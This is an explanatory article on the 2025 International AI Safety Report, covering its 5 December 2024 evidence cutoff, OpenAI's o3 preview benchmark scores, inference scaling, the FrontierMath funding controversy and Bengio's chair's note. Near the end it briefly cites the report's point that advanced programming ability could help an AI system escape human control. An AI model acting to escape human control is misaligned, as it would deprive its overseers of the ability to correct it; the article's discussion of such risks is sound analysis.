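# Capability results released after the 2025 International AI Safety Report's writing cutoff

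## What is the International AI Safety Report, and why did it stop taking in evidence on 5 December 2024?

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they carry and what techniques exist for managing those risks. Governments asked for it, and independent researchers wrote it under Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The first full edition ("the report") came out on 29 January 2025. According to its introduction, it considers evidence published before 5 December 2024 (Bengio, 2025).

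That left a gap of 55 days. On 20 December, the American company OpenAI announced test scores for a new model called o3 that were well above those of any earlier model on several hard tests. The writing period had already ended, so Bengio put a two-page note about o3 near the front of the report, warning readers that AI had advanced since then.

### Who asked for it and who wrote it

The report's mandate comes from the first AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, records that the countries there agreed to support an international and independent report on the most advanced AI, to be published before the next summit. The UK commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to lead the work. The statement also specified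 that the report would summarise the best existing research and would not produce new material or recommend policies. A survey of this kind needs a cutoff date for new evidence.

Bengio counts 96 contributors, which the UK Government's launch press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, rounds up to 100. Thirty-three of them formed the Expert Advisory Panel, with one nominee each from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. A writing group from universities and research institutes drafted the report, with advice from senior figures such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The UK government's AI Safety Institute hosted the secretariat.

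The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out the project's principles and procedures, gives the panel an advisory role and leaves decisions to the chair, Bengio. He had the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the wording of the final version. The press release names the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, as the inspiration, but governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, and no government had that power over this report.

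### The timetable

The procedures called for two publications, one in the second quarter of 2024 and one in the fourth. The first, an interim report by 75 experts, came out on schedule, in time for a summit in Seoul. In a closing note to that report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) acknowledged that the short time available had left many important issues out or only briefly covered. In the accompanying press release of 17 May 2024, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, the UK Government said it expected the full version at the end of 2024, in time for the next summit, in France. The full version was instead published in late January 2025, and the summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Kyle (2025), the British technology secretary, sent a copy to the chair of a parliamentary committee on the day of publication.

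| Date | Event | Days from the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Interim report | 202 before |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 84 before |
| 5 December 2024 | Cutoff for evidence | 0 |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 | 15 after |
| 20 January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1 | 46 after |
| 29 January 2025 | Publication of the report | 55 after |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | 67–68 after |

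The report was published forty days after the o3 announcement, which left enough time to write a note but probably too little to rework the chapters. If publication had not slipped from the fourth quarter of 2024 into the new year, o3 would have been announced either after the report came out or only a few days before, and Bengio would have had little or no time to write anything about it.

### Why the evidence stopped when it did

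The cutoff was probably set by the date of the Paris summit. Delegates needed the report before 10 February, and it had to go through several slow steps first. This is an inference, because the procedures contain no rule about a cutoff and the report's introduction gives the date without a reason.

Agreement was probably the hardest of these to speed up. Under the UK Government's procedures, the panel meets at least twice while a report is in preparation and comments on drafts, and the secretariat collects the comments and coordinates the edits. Bengio and the secretariat try to bring the members to a consensus, and if they can't, Bengio decides. The panel then receives a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees can have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix. In the interim report, for example, Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, objected that the general tone was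 "excessively negative" and might leave policymakers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. Members can't sensibly decide whether to dissent from a text that is still changing, so the evidence has to be fixed for at least this last round.

Bengio kept companies out of the review of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. For the full report, 19 civil society organisations and 14 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, sent comments. The list of reviewers does not include OpenAI, whose model disrupted the report's timetable.

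Editing also contributed to the delay, because the main text runs to more than 200 pages before the references and its chapters depend on one another. For example, a claim about how well models write software supports other claims about cyberattacks, jobs and loss of control, so anyone who changes it has to check the others. Christmas and New Year also fell within the 55 days. Translation explains none of the delay. The UK Government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the official web page for the report, gained its translated summaries only on 18 February, after the summit.

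The procedures don't date these steps, and some rounds of comment surely came before 5 December. Still, Bengio calls that day the end of the writing period, which suggests that drafting stopped when the team stopped taking in evidence. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes a similar sequence, in which subject experts read early drafts before the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society read a consolidated one. It considered evidence published before December 2025 and came out in February 2026. The team had known for a year what a late result could do and again left about two months, so the gap looks like the time it normally takes to consult this many people rather than a result of poor planning.

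The cutoff date kept o3 out of the main text, and it was probably the only reason. The evidence for o3 came from a company announcement, but the International AI Safety Report also used OpenAI's own published scores for o1, the model that OpenAI previewed in September. The report committed to high-quality sources and listed a clear account of methods and their limitations among the signs of quality, but it did not require peer review.

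### Reasoning models and inference scaling

The models o1, o3 and R1 are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

A puzzle shows the difference. A snail climbs three metres up a ten-metre wall each day and slips back two each night. On which day does it reach the top? A model that answers at once may well give day ten, since the snail gains one metre every 24 hours. A reasoning model first writes down that the snail is at one metre after the first night, two after the second, and seven after the seventh. On day eight, the snail climbs the last three metres and reaches the top before it can slip back.

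Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. Inference scaling means giving a trained model more computing power for each problem to get better answers. For the snail puzzle, a developer could let the model write a longer chain of thought, in which it checks whether day seven would have been enough, or run the puzzle 20 times and take the most common answer. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, plans or repeated attempts.

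The approach had shown its worth before the cutoff. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Bengio reports, o1 scored 83% and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, scored 13%. Two studies from 2024 measured how performance grows as a model gets more computing power per problem, and found that it grows roughly with the logarithm. In symbols,

score ≈ *a* + *b* · log₁₀(*C*),

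where *C* is the computing power spent on each problem and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the test. Every tenfold increase in *C* then adds the same number of points, *b*. If the first tenfold increase lifts a score from 50% to 60%, reaching 70% takes a hundred times the original computing power. (The rule cannot hold all the way up, since no score passes 100%.) So a developer can often buy a better score, at a price that climbs steeply, and a score means little unless one knows how much computing power went into it.

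OpenAI announced o3 only 99 days after it released o1-preview. At that pace, the 55 days between the report's cutoff and its publication are a long time.

### Six tests

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Six benchmarks come up often in discussions of o3, and they measure quite different things.

GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that people without PhD-level knowledge of the subject cannot answer reliably, even with internet access. Experts with a PhD in the question's field answer about 70% correctly, and o1-preview had matched that by September 2024.

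In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), secondary-school students who have done well in an earlier contest get three hours to solve 15 problems. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A typical entrant solves around five problems.

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. One problem can take a specialist hours or days. As of December 2024, nobody had measured how people score on the whole set.

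The secrecy is meant to keep solutions out of models' training data. Bengio notes that some models had seen the solutions to benchmark problems in training, and then scored well without being able to do the same kind of task in practice.

Two of the tests are about programming. In SWE-bench Verified, an AI system is given 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects and has to change the code to fix each problem. Automatic tests check whether each fix works. There is no percentage score for people, but human programmers have already solved every task once, because the tasks are based on fixes that the projects had accepted.

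Codeforces is a website that runs timed programming contests, in which competitors solve short puzzles that require a correct and fast algorithm. Competitors receive ratings, as chess players do, and those who reach 2,400 earn the title of grandmaster.

ARC-AGI puzzles require almost no knowledge. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each a "before" and an "after", and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Ordinary adults solve roughly two thirds to three quarters of the public puzzles, and for years that was far more than any language model could solve.

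## What did OpenAI announce about o3 in December 2024, and what could be known about it then?

OpenAI announced o3 in a livestream on 20 December 2024, the last of twelve daily announcements before Christmas. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said at the start that the company would not launch the model that day. Much of the stream covered test scores. According to Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, a machine-made transcript of the stream, safety researchers could apply for early access until 10 January, and OpenAI planned to release a smaller model called o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 shortly after.

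OpenAI never publicly released the version it showed that day. The o3 released in April 2025 was a different version, so we call the December one the o3 preview.

### The scores

| Test | o3 preview | Earlier scores | Who ran the test | Stated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI, low compute | 75.7% | 32% (o1), 53% (best of any system) | ARC Prize | 6 attempts per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI, high compute | 87.5% | as above | ARC Prize | 1,024 attempts per puzzle |
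| FrontierMath | 25.2% | about 2% (best of any model) | OpenAI | "aggressive" computing power |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 48.9% (o1), 55% (best of any system) | OpenAI | none |
| Codeforces | 2727 | 1891 (o1) | OpenAI | "most aggressive" computing power |
| AIME 2024 | 96.7% | 83.3% (o1) | OpenAI | none |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.7% | 78.0% (o1) | OpenAI | none |

Most of the o1 figures come from OpenAI's own charts, which Willison (2024) copied down in *Live blog* as they appeared on screen. The o1 score on SWE-bench Verified is o3's score minus the 22.8-point lead reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024). The researcher Jeremy Berman achieved the 53% on ARC-AGI by combining Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with genetic algorithms and a code interpreter, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI,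 sparking debate on AI reasoning*.

The AIME score corresponds to 29 of the 30 problems in that year's two exams, of which o1 had solved 25. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, told viewers that o3 often missed just one question. Scores were now too close to the maximum to distinguish a very good model from a better one, and Chen acknowledged this problem with several of the tests. On GPQA Diamond, even a model that answered every question correctly might score below 100%, because some of the reference answers may be wrong and nobody knows how many.

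o3's estimated Codeforces rating was 836 points higher than o1's. In a chess-style rating system, a lead of that size means the stronger side should win more than 99 contests in 100. One commentator calculated that only about 174 people in the world had a higher rating than o3. OpenAI estimated o3's rating from recent contests the model had not seen, not from live competition.

The AIME, GPQA and SWE-bench problems and their solutions were available online, so a model may have been trained on them. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, raised this concern in a thread collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3 oh my* (2024), but said that two other test sets, ARC-AGI and FrontierMath, were "strongly guaranteed to be uncontaminated". o3 had also improved most over earlier models on these two tests, so the case for o3 depended heavily on them, though both turned out to have complications.

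### How ARC Prize tested the model

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI competition, is the only outside organization known to have tested the o3 preview before OpenAI announced it. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019, described the test on the day of the announcement in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

The headline scores come from 100 "semi-private" puzzles. ARC Prize does not publish these, so a model can't have learned the solutions from the web. They are only semi-private because testing a company's model requires sending the puzzles to that company's servers. ARC Prize also tested o3 on 400 public puzzles for comparison. At OpenAI's direction, it used two settings, which differed in how many times the model tried each puzzle.

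| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Text generated per semi-private puzzle | 335,000 tokens | 57 million tokens |
| Time per semi-private puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Score on the 100 semi-private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on the 400 public puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Cost per semi-private puzzle at December 2024 prices | about $20 | about $3,400 |

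o3 apparently reasoned for about the same length per attempt in both settings, but made 170 times as many attempts in the high one. Dividing the token counts by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes) per attempt at a semi-private puzzle in either setting. On the livestream, however, Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, described the high setting as asking o3 to "think longer". OpenAI did not explain how the system got from 1,024 attempts to a final answer.

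The costs in the last row had to be reconstructed because ARC Prize has since repriced its table twice. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) reports one of the original figures, $6,677 for the low-compute run on the 400 public puzzles. That run used 111 million tokens, or about $60 per million. At that rate, a semi-private puzzle cost about $20 at the low setting and $3,400 at the high setting. ARC Prize had not published the cost of the high setting, so Willison multiplied $6,677 by 172, the foundation's figure for the difference in computing power, to get about $1.15 million for the public set. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. Its public leaderboard limited the cost of a whole run to $10,000, so the low-compute score of 75.7% took first place and the high-compute score of 87.5% did not qualify.

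OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. None of these were test puzzles, and the training set is meant for training. But ARC-AGI is meant to measure how well a system handles a kind of task it has not practised, and ARC Prize had no version of o3 without this training for comparison. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that a solver should not need this kind of practice, and wanted to see o3 tested on variants of the puzzles. An OpenAI researcher replied to critics that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data and that the company had not tuned the final model on them.

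Training for ARC-AGI probably explains only a small part of the jump. Mowshowitz points out that earlier record holders had also trained for it, often on far larger sets of artificial puzzles, and had still done much worse. Mike Bober-Irizar raised a more interesting objection. He noticed that language models do worse as the grids get bigger, although people don't. When he tested o1-mini on enlarged versions of puzzles with the same solutions, it solved 80% fewer. Perhaps o3 was the first model that could read the larger grids reliably, and some of the jump came from better perception rather than better reasoning.

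The 53% score also understates how close ARC-AGI was to being solved. Chollet mentions that many small, low-compute programs from the foundation's contest, combined, could already reach 81% on another hidden set of puzzles.

### Five points for every tenfold increase

The two settings make it possible to put a number on inference scaling. By the logarithmic rule, each tenfold increase in computing power adds *b* points. On the semi-private puzzles,

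*b* ≈ (87.5 − 75.7) / log₁₀(172) = 11.8 / 2.24 ≈ 5.3.

Using 172 times the computing power raised the score by 11.8 points, or a little over five points for each tenfold increase. On the public puzzles, the gain was about four points per tenfold increase.

This shows that extra computing power still helped at a scale far beyond ordinary use, but only slowly. Computing power alone is also unlikely to explain the gap between o3 and o1. OpenAI had run o1 at three settings, and it scored 25%, 31% and 32%. To get from 32% to 75.7% at 5.3 points per tenfold increase in computing power, o1 would have needed more than eight such increases, or over a hundred million times as much computing power. The rate for o1 may well have been different, but the gap is so large that most of it must come from something else, such as better training.

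Two points cannot show the shape of the curve, though. A straight line would fit them, but so would a curve that rose to 87% by the fiftieth attempt and stayed flat for the other 974. ARC Prize would have needed results from a few settings in between to tell these apart. The scores are also imprecise, because with only 100 puzzles the lower one has a standard error of about four points.

The line is a poor basis for extrapolation. If the rule held up to 100%, the last 12.5 points would take another 230-fold increase in compute and cost around $800,000 per puzzle. More likely, the model would never reach 100%, since even at the high setting it failed about 9% of the public puzzles, including some that people find easy.

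### The two bars in the FrontierMath chart

OpenAI's FrontierMath chart showed o3 at 25.2% and the previous best at 2.0%. The o3 bar was dark up to roughly 7 or 8% and lighter from there to 25.2%. Nobody on the livestream explained the two shades, although Chen said the 25% came from "aggressive test time settings".

Readers had to guess what the dark and light parts of the bar meant. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* interpreted them, by analogy with ARC-AGI, as six attempts per problem and the best of a thousand. But later in the stream, an OpenAI researcher presenting a similar chart for o3-mini said that the solid bars were "pass@1", which means one attempt per problem. The dark part was therefore probably o3's score with a single attempt. The light part would then be its score when it made many attempts and settled on one answer, for example the most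 common one. This is easy to do on FrontierMath because a program can compare the answers.

Tamay Besiroglu, the associate director of Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, described the 25.2% as a pass@1 result, so the system seems to have submitted one answer per problem. That makes the score legitimate, though it was expensive to achieve. Counting a problem as solved whenever any one of a thousand attempts was right would have inflated the score, because a user with a new problem cannot know which attempt to trust.

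The comparison with 2% is harder to defend. According to Besiroglu, o1-preview solved about 2% of the problems on the first attempt and about 6% when one correct answer in eight attempts was enough. Under the same conditions, the improvement was probably from 2% to 7 or 8%, which is still a big step for three months. The rest of the rise to 25.2% came from computing power, and OpenAI did not disclose how much it used.

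The problems also vary in difficulty. About a quarter are at the level of olympiads or hard undergraduate exams, half need graduate-level knowledge, and a quarter resemble research. The mathematician Terence Tao had predicted that FrontierMath problems would resist AI for several years, but he had seen only the hardest kind. In principle, a model could score 25% by solving only the easiest quarter. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote on 21 December that o3 had solved problems of all three kinds, though it probably still struggled with the hardest.

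### Who had paid for FrontierMath

When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, it stressed that the problems were new and unpublished but did not mention that OpenAI had paid for them. The funding became public on 20 December, the day of the o3 announcement, but hardly anyone noticed. The fifth version of the FrontierMath paper, released that day, added a sentence thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark".

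The row began around 19 January 2025 with a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Slashdot's *AI Benchmarking Organization Criticized For Waiting To Disclose Funding from OpenAI* identified the poster, whose username was Meemi, as a contractor for Epoch AI. Meemi wrote that many of the mathematicians who supplied problems had not known about OpenAI's role, even though Epoch AI had told them to keep the problems secure and not discuss them by email. Meemi had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and the answers.

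Besiroglu confirmed this in a reply, writing that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions but had verbally agreed not to use them for training. He apologised for the secrecy and attributed it to the contract. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them all, and had the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. The contract had in fact allowed Epoch AI to tell its contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, as long as it did not name the company in public.

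The business press had covered the story by 21 January, and *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quoted Besiroglu's admission. When the International AI Safety Report came out on 29 January, the funding had been public for 40 days and OpenAI's access to the problems had been public for at least eight.

The crudest way OpenAI's access to FrontierMath could have inflated o3's score was through training on the solutions, which the verbal agreement forbade. Several people in the LessWrong discussion worried more that a company able to run the test whenever it likes could test many versions of a model and keep the best one, without training on any of the problems. The agreement, as Besiroglu described it, did not cover this. McAleese then stated publicly that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 in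 any way. The timing makes this plausible, because mathematicians had only started writing the problems in the autumn.

Glazer believed the score. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying that Epoch AI could vouch for it only after testing the model on the holdout set. Montti reported in Search Engine Journal that Glazer promised this test would be "airtight". Epoch AI had not run the test in January, and could not have run it in December because the holdout set was not yet finished. Readers therefore had to rely on OpenAI's own report of the 25.2%. The same was true of the SWE-bench, AIME, GPQA and Codeforces scores, but OpenAI had not presented those as its safeguard against contamination.

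### How experts read the results

Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, recalls that the industry had been debating whether progress was slowing down in the weeks before the announcement. People who had expected a slowdown, or at least a pause, then had to account for o3.

Chollet's reaction was notable because he had argued for years that language models could not adapt to new tasks, and had designed ARC-AGI to show it. He now called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". But he denied that o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. His reasons were that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles and that early evidence suggested it might score under 30% on the next version of the test, where a smart person would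 get more than 95%.

The people behind FrontierMath were also surprised. Besiroglu's median forecast had been that AI would reach 25% at the end of 2025, so the result came a year early. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written by an official at the European AI Office in a personal capacity, describes asking Glazer about the result the next day and finding him shocked too. Glazer expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Once o3-mini was available to try, the official concluded that they had both read too much into the score.

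Noam Brown of OpenAI pointed out that the company announced o3 only three months after o1, and he saw every reason to expect the trend to continue. Three months slightly understates the gap, because OpenAI had put o1-preview through safety testing before announcing it but announced o3 when that testing was just starting. Mowshowitz put the real gap at four to five months. He added that part of the gain came from spending over $1,000 on a single task, an approach that a company can't repeat many times.

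Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, was the harshest of the sceptics. When the funding story broke, he told Fortune that the presentation of o3 had been "manipulative and disgraceful" and that OpenAI had designed it to make o3 look closer to AGI than it was. The charge of manipulation is hard to prove. Nobody on the livestream called o3 AGI, but Kamradt, OpenAI's guest, did say that beating ARC-AGI would be an important milestone towards general intelligence, and then announced o3's score. Marcus made a more solid complaint in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, where he wrote that there had been no outside scientific scrutiny, and that without it nobody could really know what the advance was or how much it mattered.

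Less hostile observers agreed with him on this. Mitchell, in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, called the results "very impressive". The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich also saw an impressive leap. But he said in a New Scientist article, *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, that its full significance would stay unclear until someone replicated the result with an open model.

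### What nobody outside could check in January 2025

No outsiders except ARC Prize could query o3, and the safety researchers who applied for access were to get o3-mini first. In *AI reaches human-level performance on general intelligence test*, which PsyPost published on 31 January, two days after the report came out, Bennett and Perrier (2025) noted that almost everything about o3 was still unknown.

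OpenAI also kept the method secret. Chollet guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought, with a second model judging which were promising, much as a chess program searches through moves. Others thought that it worked like o1 but had more training. McAleese's description, "further scaling up reinforcement learning beyond o1", favours the second view. (Reinforcement learning means letting a model attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed.) If more training of the same kind was enough, OpenAI could expect further gains soon and competitors could copy the approach. If o3 instead relied on an elaborate search each time it answered, the best results would have stayed expensive for longer.

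It was also unclear how well o3 would do at open-ended work. A computer can mark the answers in all six tests, which are letters, numbers, grids or programs that have to pass checks. Mowshowitz argued that reasoning models should be strongest in such areas, because automatic marking also makes it easy to train them. Most jobs, by contrast, go on for days, start with a vague goal, and often produce results that nobody can be sure are right. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, wondered whether o3 could work productively for a long time on a project with poor feedback, such as researching a topic, without going badly wrong. OpenAI had published no results that would help answer her question.

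## What did the chair's note say, and how was it tied to the rest of the report?

The note fills pages 11 and 12 of the report, between a page of general information and the key findings. It is titled "Update on latest AI advances after the writing of this report: Chair's note" and has four paragraphs and a chart. In his foreword, three pages earlier, Bengio mentions that new models score better in programming and science, but he doesn't mention o3.

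### What Bengio wrote about capabilities

The four paragraphs contain no test scores; those are all in the chart. Bengio writes that OpenAI's early results show that o3 performs significantly better than any previous model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and the announced scores support this. He adds that on some tests o3 outperforms "many (but not all) human experts". That also seems right, but only two of the six tests, GPQA Diamond and Codeforces, allow this comparison.

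The chair's strongest word is "breakthrough", which he uses for a result on an abstract reasoning test. He doesn't name the test in the text, but it can only be ARC-AGI. He writes that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought it was out of reach. The main text's section on future capabilities gives a rather different impression, because it lists ARC among the hard tests on which some language models, or systems built with them, had already performed well. Both statements can be true, since the best score before o3 was 53%, but readers have to work that out.

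Bengio also did not mention that OpenAI had used ARC-AGI puzzles in training or that the higher score took a huge number of attempts, though ARC Prize had published both facts with the result. A policymaker who read only the note would not have learned how expensive the higher score was to achieve.

The note's first paragraph ends with the caveat that there was no public information about what o3 could do in the real world, particularly on more open-ended tasks. This was accurate, and probably the most useful warning the chair could give about tests that a computer can mark.

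In the second paragraph, Bengio calls the results evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate". This is a cautious claim. The main text already allowed for anything from slow to extremely rapid progress, and Bengio doesn't rule out slow progress. But he mentions only fast progress, so a reader can infer that he now thought slow progress less likely, though he doesn't say by how much.

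Bengio's more specific claim is that inference scaling "may help overcome previous limitations". The writers had already said almost the same about o1 in the main text, where they described inference scaling as a possible way past earlier limits and as an alternative if larger training runs stopped producing gains. The o3 results were a second, more striking example.

But the claim gives inference scaling too much credit. The ARC-AGI results suggest that most of o3's lead over o1 probably came from better training, which Bengio doesn't mention. In his defense, the two are hard to separate, because training teaches a reasoning model to make good use of a long chain of thought. Still, the distinction matters for predicting what comes next, and later publications in the series draw it. The *First Key Update*, a UK Government-backed follow-up that Bengio and 72 co-authors issued in October 2025,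 attributes the year's progress mainly to new training techniques for step-by-step reasoning and to enhancements at the time of use.

Bengio acknowledges that inference scaling generally makes models more expensive to use. He mentions R1, the model DeepSeek released in January, only as a sign that researchers are succeeding in lowering this cost. He doesn't mention how well it performed or that anyone could download it, although the main text has a section on the risks of models released this way.

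Bengio ends the paragraph by writing that the o3 results underline the need to understand how AI developers' own use of AI affects the speed of progress. The report's main text has more evidence on this than the o3 announcement did. It describes an experiment in which AI agents and human experts worked on the same research engineering tasks. The agents did better when both had two hours or less, and the humans did better when both had eight hours or more. OpenAI had announced no comparable result for o3, so Bengio's remark raises an open question with only the programming scores as evidence.

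### What he wrote about risks

Bengio writes that the trends behind o3 "could have profound implications for AI risks". He first names cyberattacks and biological attacks, because earlier advances in science and programming had already produced more evidence for these risks. With o1, for example, OpenAI had raised its rating of biological risk from low to medium. He then lists labour market effects, loss of control and energy use as risks to which the results are "also relevant".

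However, he notes that people could also use o3's abilities to protect against malicious use and malfunctions. He then makes the note's most important point, that readers should approach all of the report's risk assessments knowing that "AI has gained capabilities since the report was written".

Bengio does not say which assessments readers should change in response to that instruction, or by how much. If better models help defenders as well as attackers, even the direction of the change is uncertain for some risks. He also doesn't distinguish between a model that exists and a model that people can use. In January 2025, o3 was available only to OpenAI and perhaps a few testers, so no criminal could have used it to write malware. The instruction was therefore mostly a warning about the months ahead for misuse, but it could apply immediately to loss of control, since a developer can lose control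 of a model it has not released.

Like the first paragraph, this one ends with the caveat that there was no evidence yet about o3's effects in the world, and no information to "confirm nor rule out" major new or immediate risks. The wording is even-handed but not reassuring, since outsiders lacked information because they had no access.

In the last paragraph, Bengio connects o3 to what the report calls the evidence dilemma. Policymakers often have to weigh the benefits and risks of coming advances before there is much scientific evidence. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait, it may be too late. Bengio takes this description almost word for word from the key findings. He recommends no policy, in keeping with the report's mandate, but calls research into o3's safety and security implications an urgent priority for "the coming weeks and months".

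### The chart

Figure 0.1 plots the scores of well-known models on several benchmarks from June 2023 to December 2024, with shading to show how far o3 exceeded the previous best. The benchmarks include FrontierMath, ARC-AGI, AIME 2024 and SWE-bench. The caption warns that some recent models, including o3, benefited from better scaffolding and more computing power during testing. The scores are therefore not directly comparable, and readers can't correct for the difference because the caption doesn't state how much more computing power those models had.

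The chart's dates are not quite comparable either. It shows o3 at its announcement date and every other model at its release date, which makes recent progress look steeper. OpenAI had said it would release o3 some time after the end of January, which would have put the point at least six weeks further to the right. Bengio's choice was reasonable because o3 had not yet been released, and he disclosed it in the caption.

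The chart's legend labels SWE-bench "Real-world software engineering", which fits poorly with the statement above the chart that nothing is known about o3's real-world capabilities. The tasks do come from real projects, but fixing a series of isolated bugs is very different from a programmer's ordinary week of work.

The caption cites nine sources. Two are from OpenAI, one is from Anthropic, and six are from people who built the tests: François Chollet for ARC-AGI, Epoch AI and its mathematicians for FrontierMath, and Carlos Jimenez and colleagues for SWE-bench. The sourcing is less independent than it looks, because Chollet's foundation was the only one of these test-makers that had run its own test of o3. The other o3 scores must have come from OpenAI.

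The caption also omits OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath and its access to most of the problems. Both facts were public by 21 January. Tamay Besiroglu, the Epoch AI researcher who confirmed them, was in the report's writing group, as was his colleague Anson Ho. Nothing indicates that either worked on the chart, and Bengio may not have heard about the matter in time. But readers needed to know about OpenAI's involvement to interpret one of the most impressive scores.

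A smaller omission is that the caption of Figure 0.1 gives only names and years, without the main text's reference numbers or the asterisks that mark material from AI companies. The asterisks are meant to help readers treat that material with appropriate caution.

### The daggers

The editors added daggers (†) to parts of the text for readers who skip the chair's note, such as those who open the report at the chapter on cyberattacks. Each dagger has a footnote that refers to the "Chair's update". Nine daggers appear between the start of the key findings and the end of section 3.2, which covers general challenges for risk management.

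| Place | What the dagger marks |
|---|---|
| Key findings | Capabilities have increased rapidly and improved further in recent months |
| Key findings | Further progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid |
| Key findings | The evidence dilemma |
| Executive summary | Experts disagree about scaling, and companies are exploring a new type of it |
| Executive summary | The evidence dilemma |
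| Section 1.2 | "Key information" box on current capabilities |
| Section 1.3 | "Key information" box on capabilities in coming years |
| Section 2.1.3 | "Key information" box on cyber offence |
| Section 2.1.4 | "Key information" box on biological and chemical attacks |

The first five are attached to particular statements. The other four are each beside the heading of a whole box, so readers can see that something in the box may be out of date, but not what. For instance, the box on current capabilities lists both things that AI can do and things that it can't, and the placement doesn't show which entries o3 had put in doubt.

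The same part of the report has 16 boxes without a dagger. Twelve are about risks: fake content, manipulation of public opinion, reliability, bias, loss of control, the labour market, the global research divide, market concentration, the environment, privacy, copyright and open-weight models. The remaining four cover how developers build general-purpose AI, risk management in general, and its technical and societal challenges.

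The omission makes sense for most of these, because a better score in mathematics changes little about copyright law. But Bengio names five risks in the note, and only the two he put first have daggers on their boxes. He called the other three (loss of control, the labour market and energy use) "also relevant". Perhaps the editors marked only the sections where they thought the link to o3 was most direct.

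Even by that standard, the section on loss of control should have had one. Its box lists "more advanced programming capabilities" among the developments that could one day help an AI system escape human control, and programming was one of the areas where o3 had improved most. The section also relies on OpenAI's tests of o1, as do the sections on cyber and biological attacks. The case for energy use is less direct but still good. According to the environment section, running AI models already accounted for 60–70% of the energy that Google and Meta spent on AI in 2022. Inference scaling would increase that share.

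Readers of these three sections could still find the note indirectly. Each section refers to section 1.3 for the outlook on capabilities, and the box there has a dagger pointing to the note. But readers will see the dagger only if they follow the reference to section 1.3.

The editors also marked the evidence dilemma inconsistently. The passage has a dagger in the key findings and the executive summary, but not in section 3.2.2, on societal challenges for policymakers, where it appears almost unchanged. This looks like the kind of oversight one would expect when people mark up a report of more than 200 pages in a hurry.

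### Whose view was it?

The title attributes the note to the chair, and Bengio's words "including myself" confirm that he was speaking for himself. The rest of the report is presented as collective work. Its opening pages state that the experts who wrote it, under the chair's leadership, "collectively had full discretion over its content", and a disclaimer adds that the report does not represent the views of the chair or any other individual. Taken literally, the disclaimer can't apply to the note, which describes what the chair used to think about ARC-AGI.

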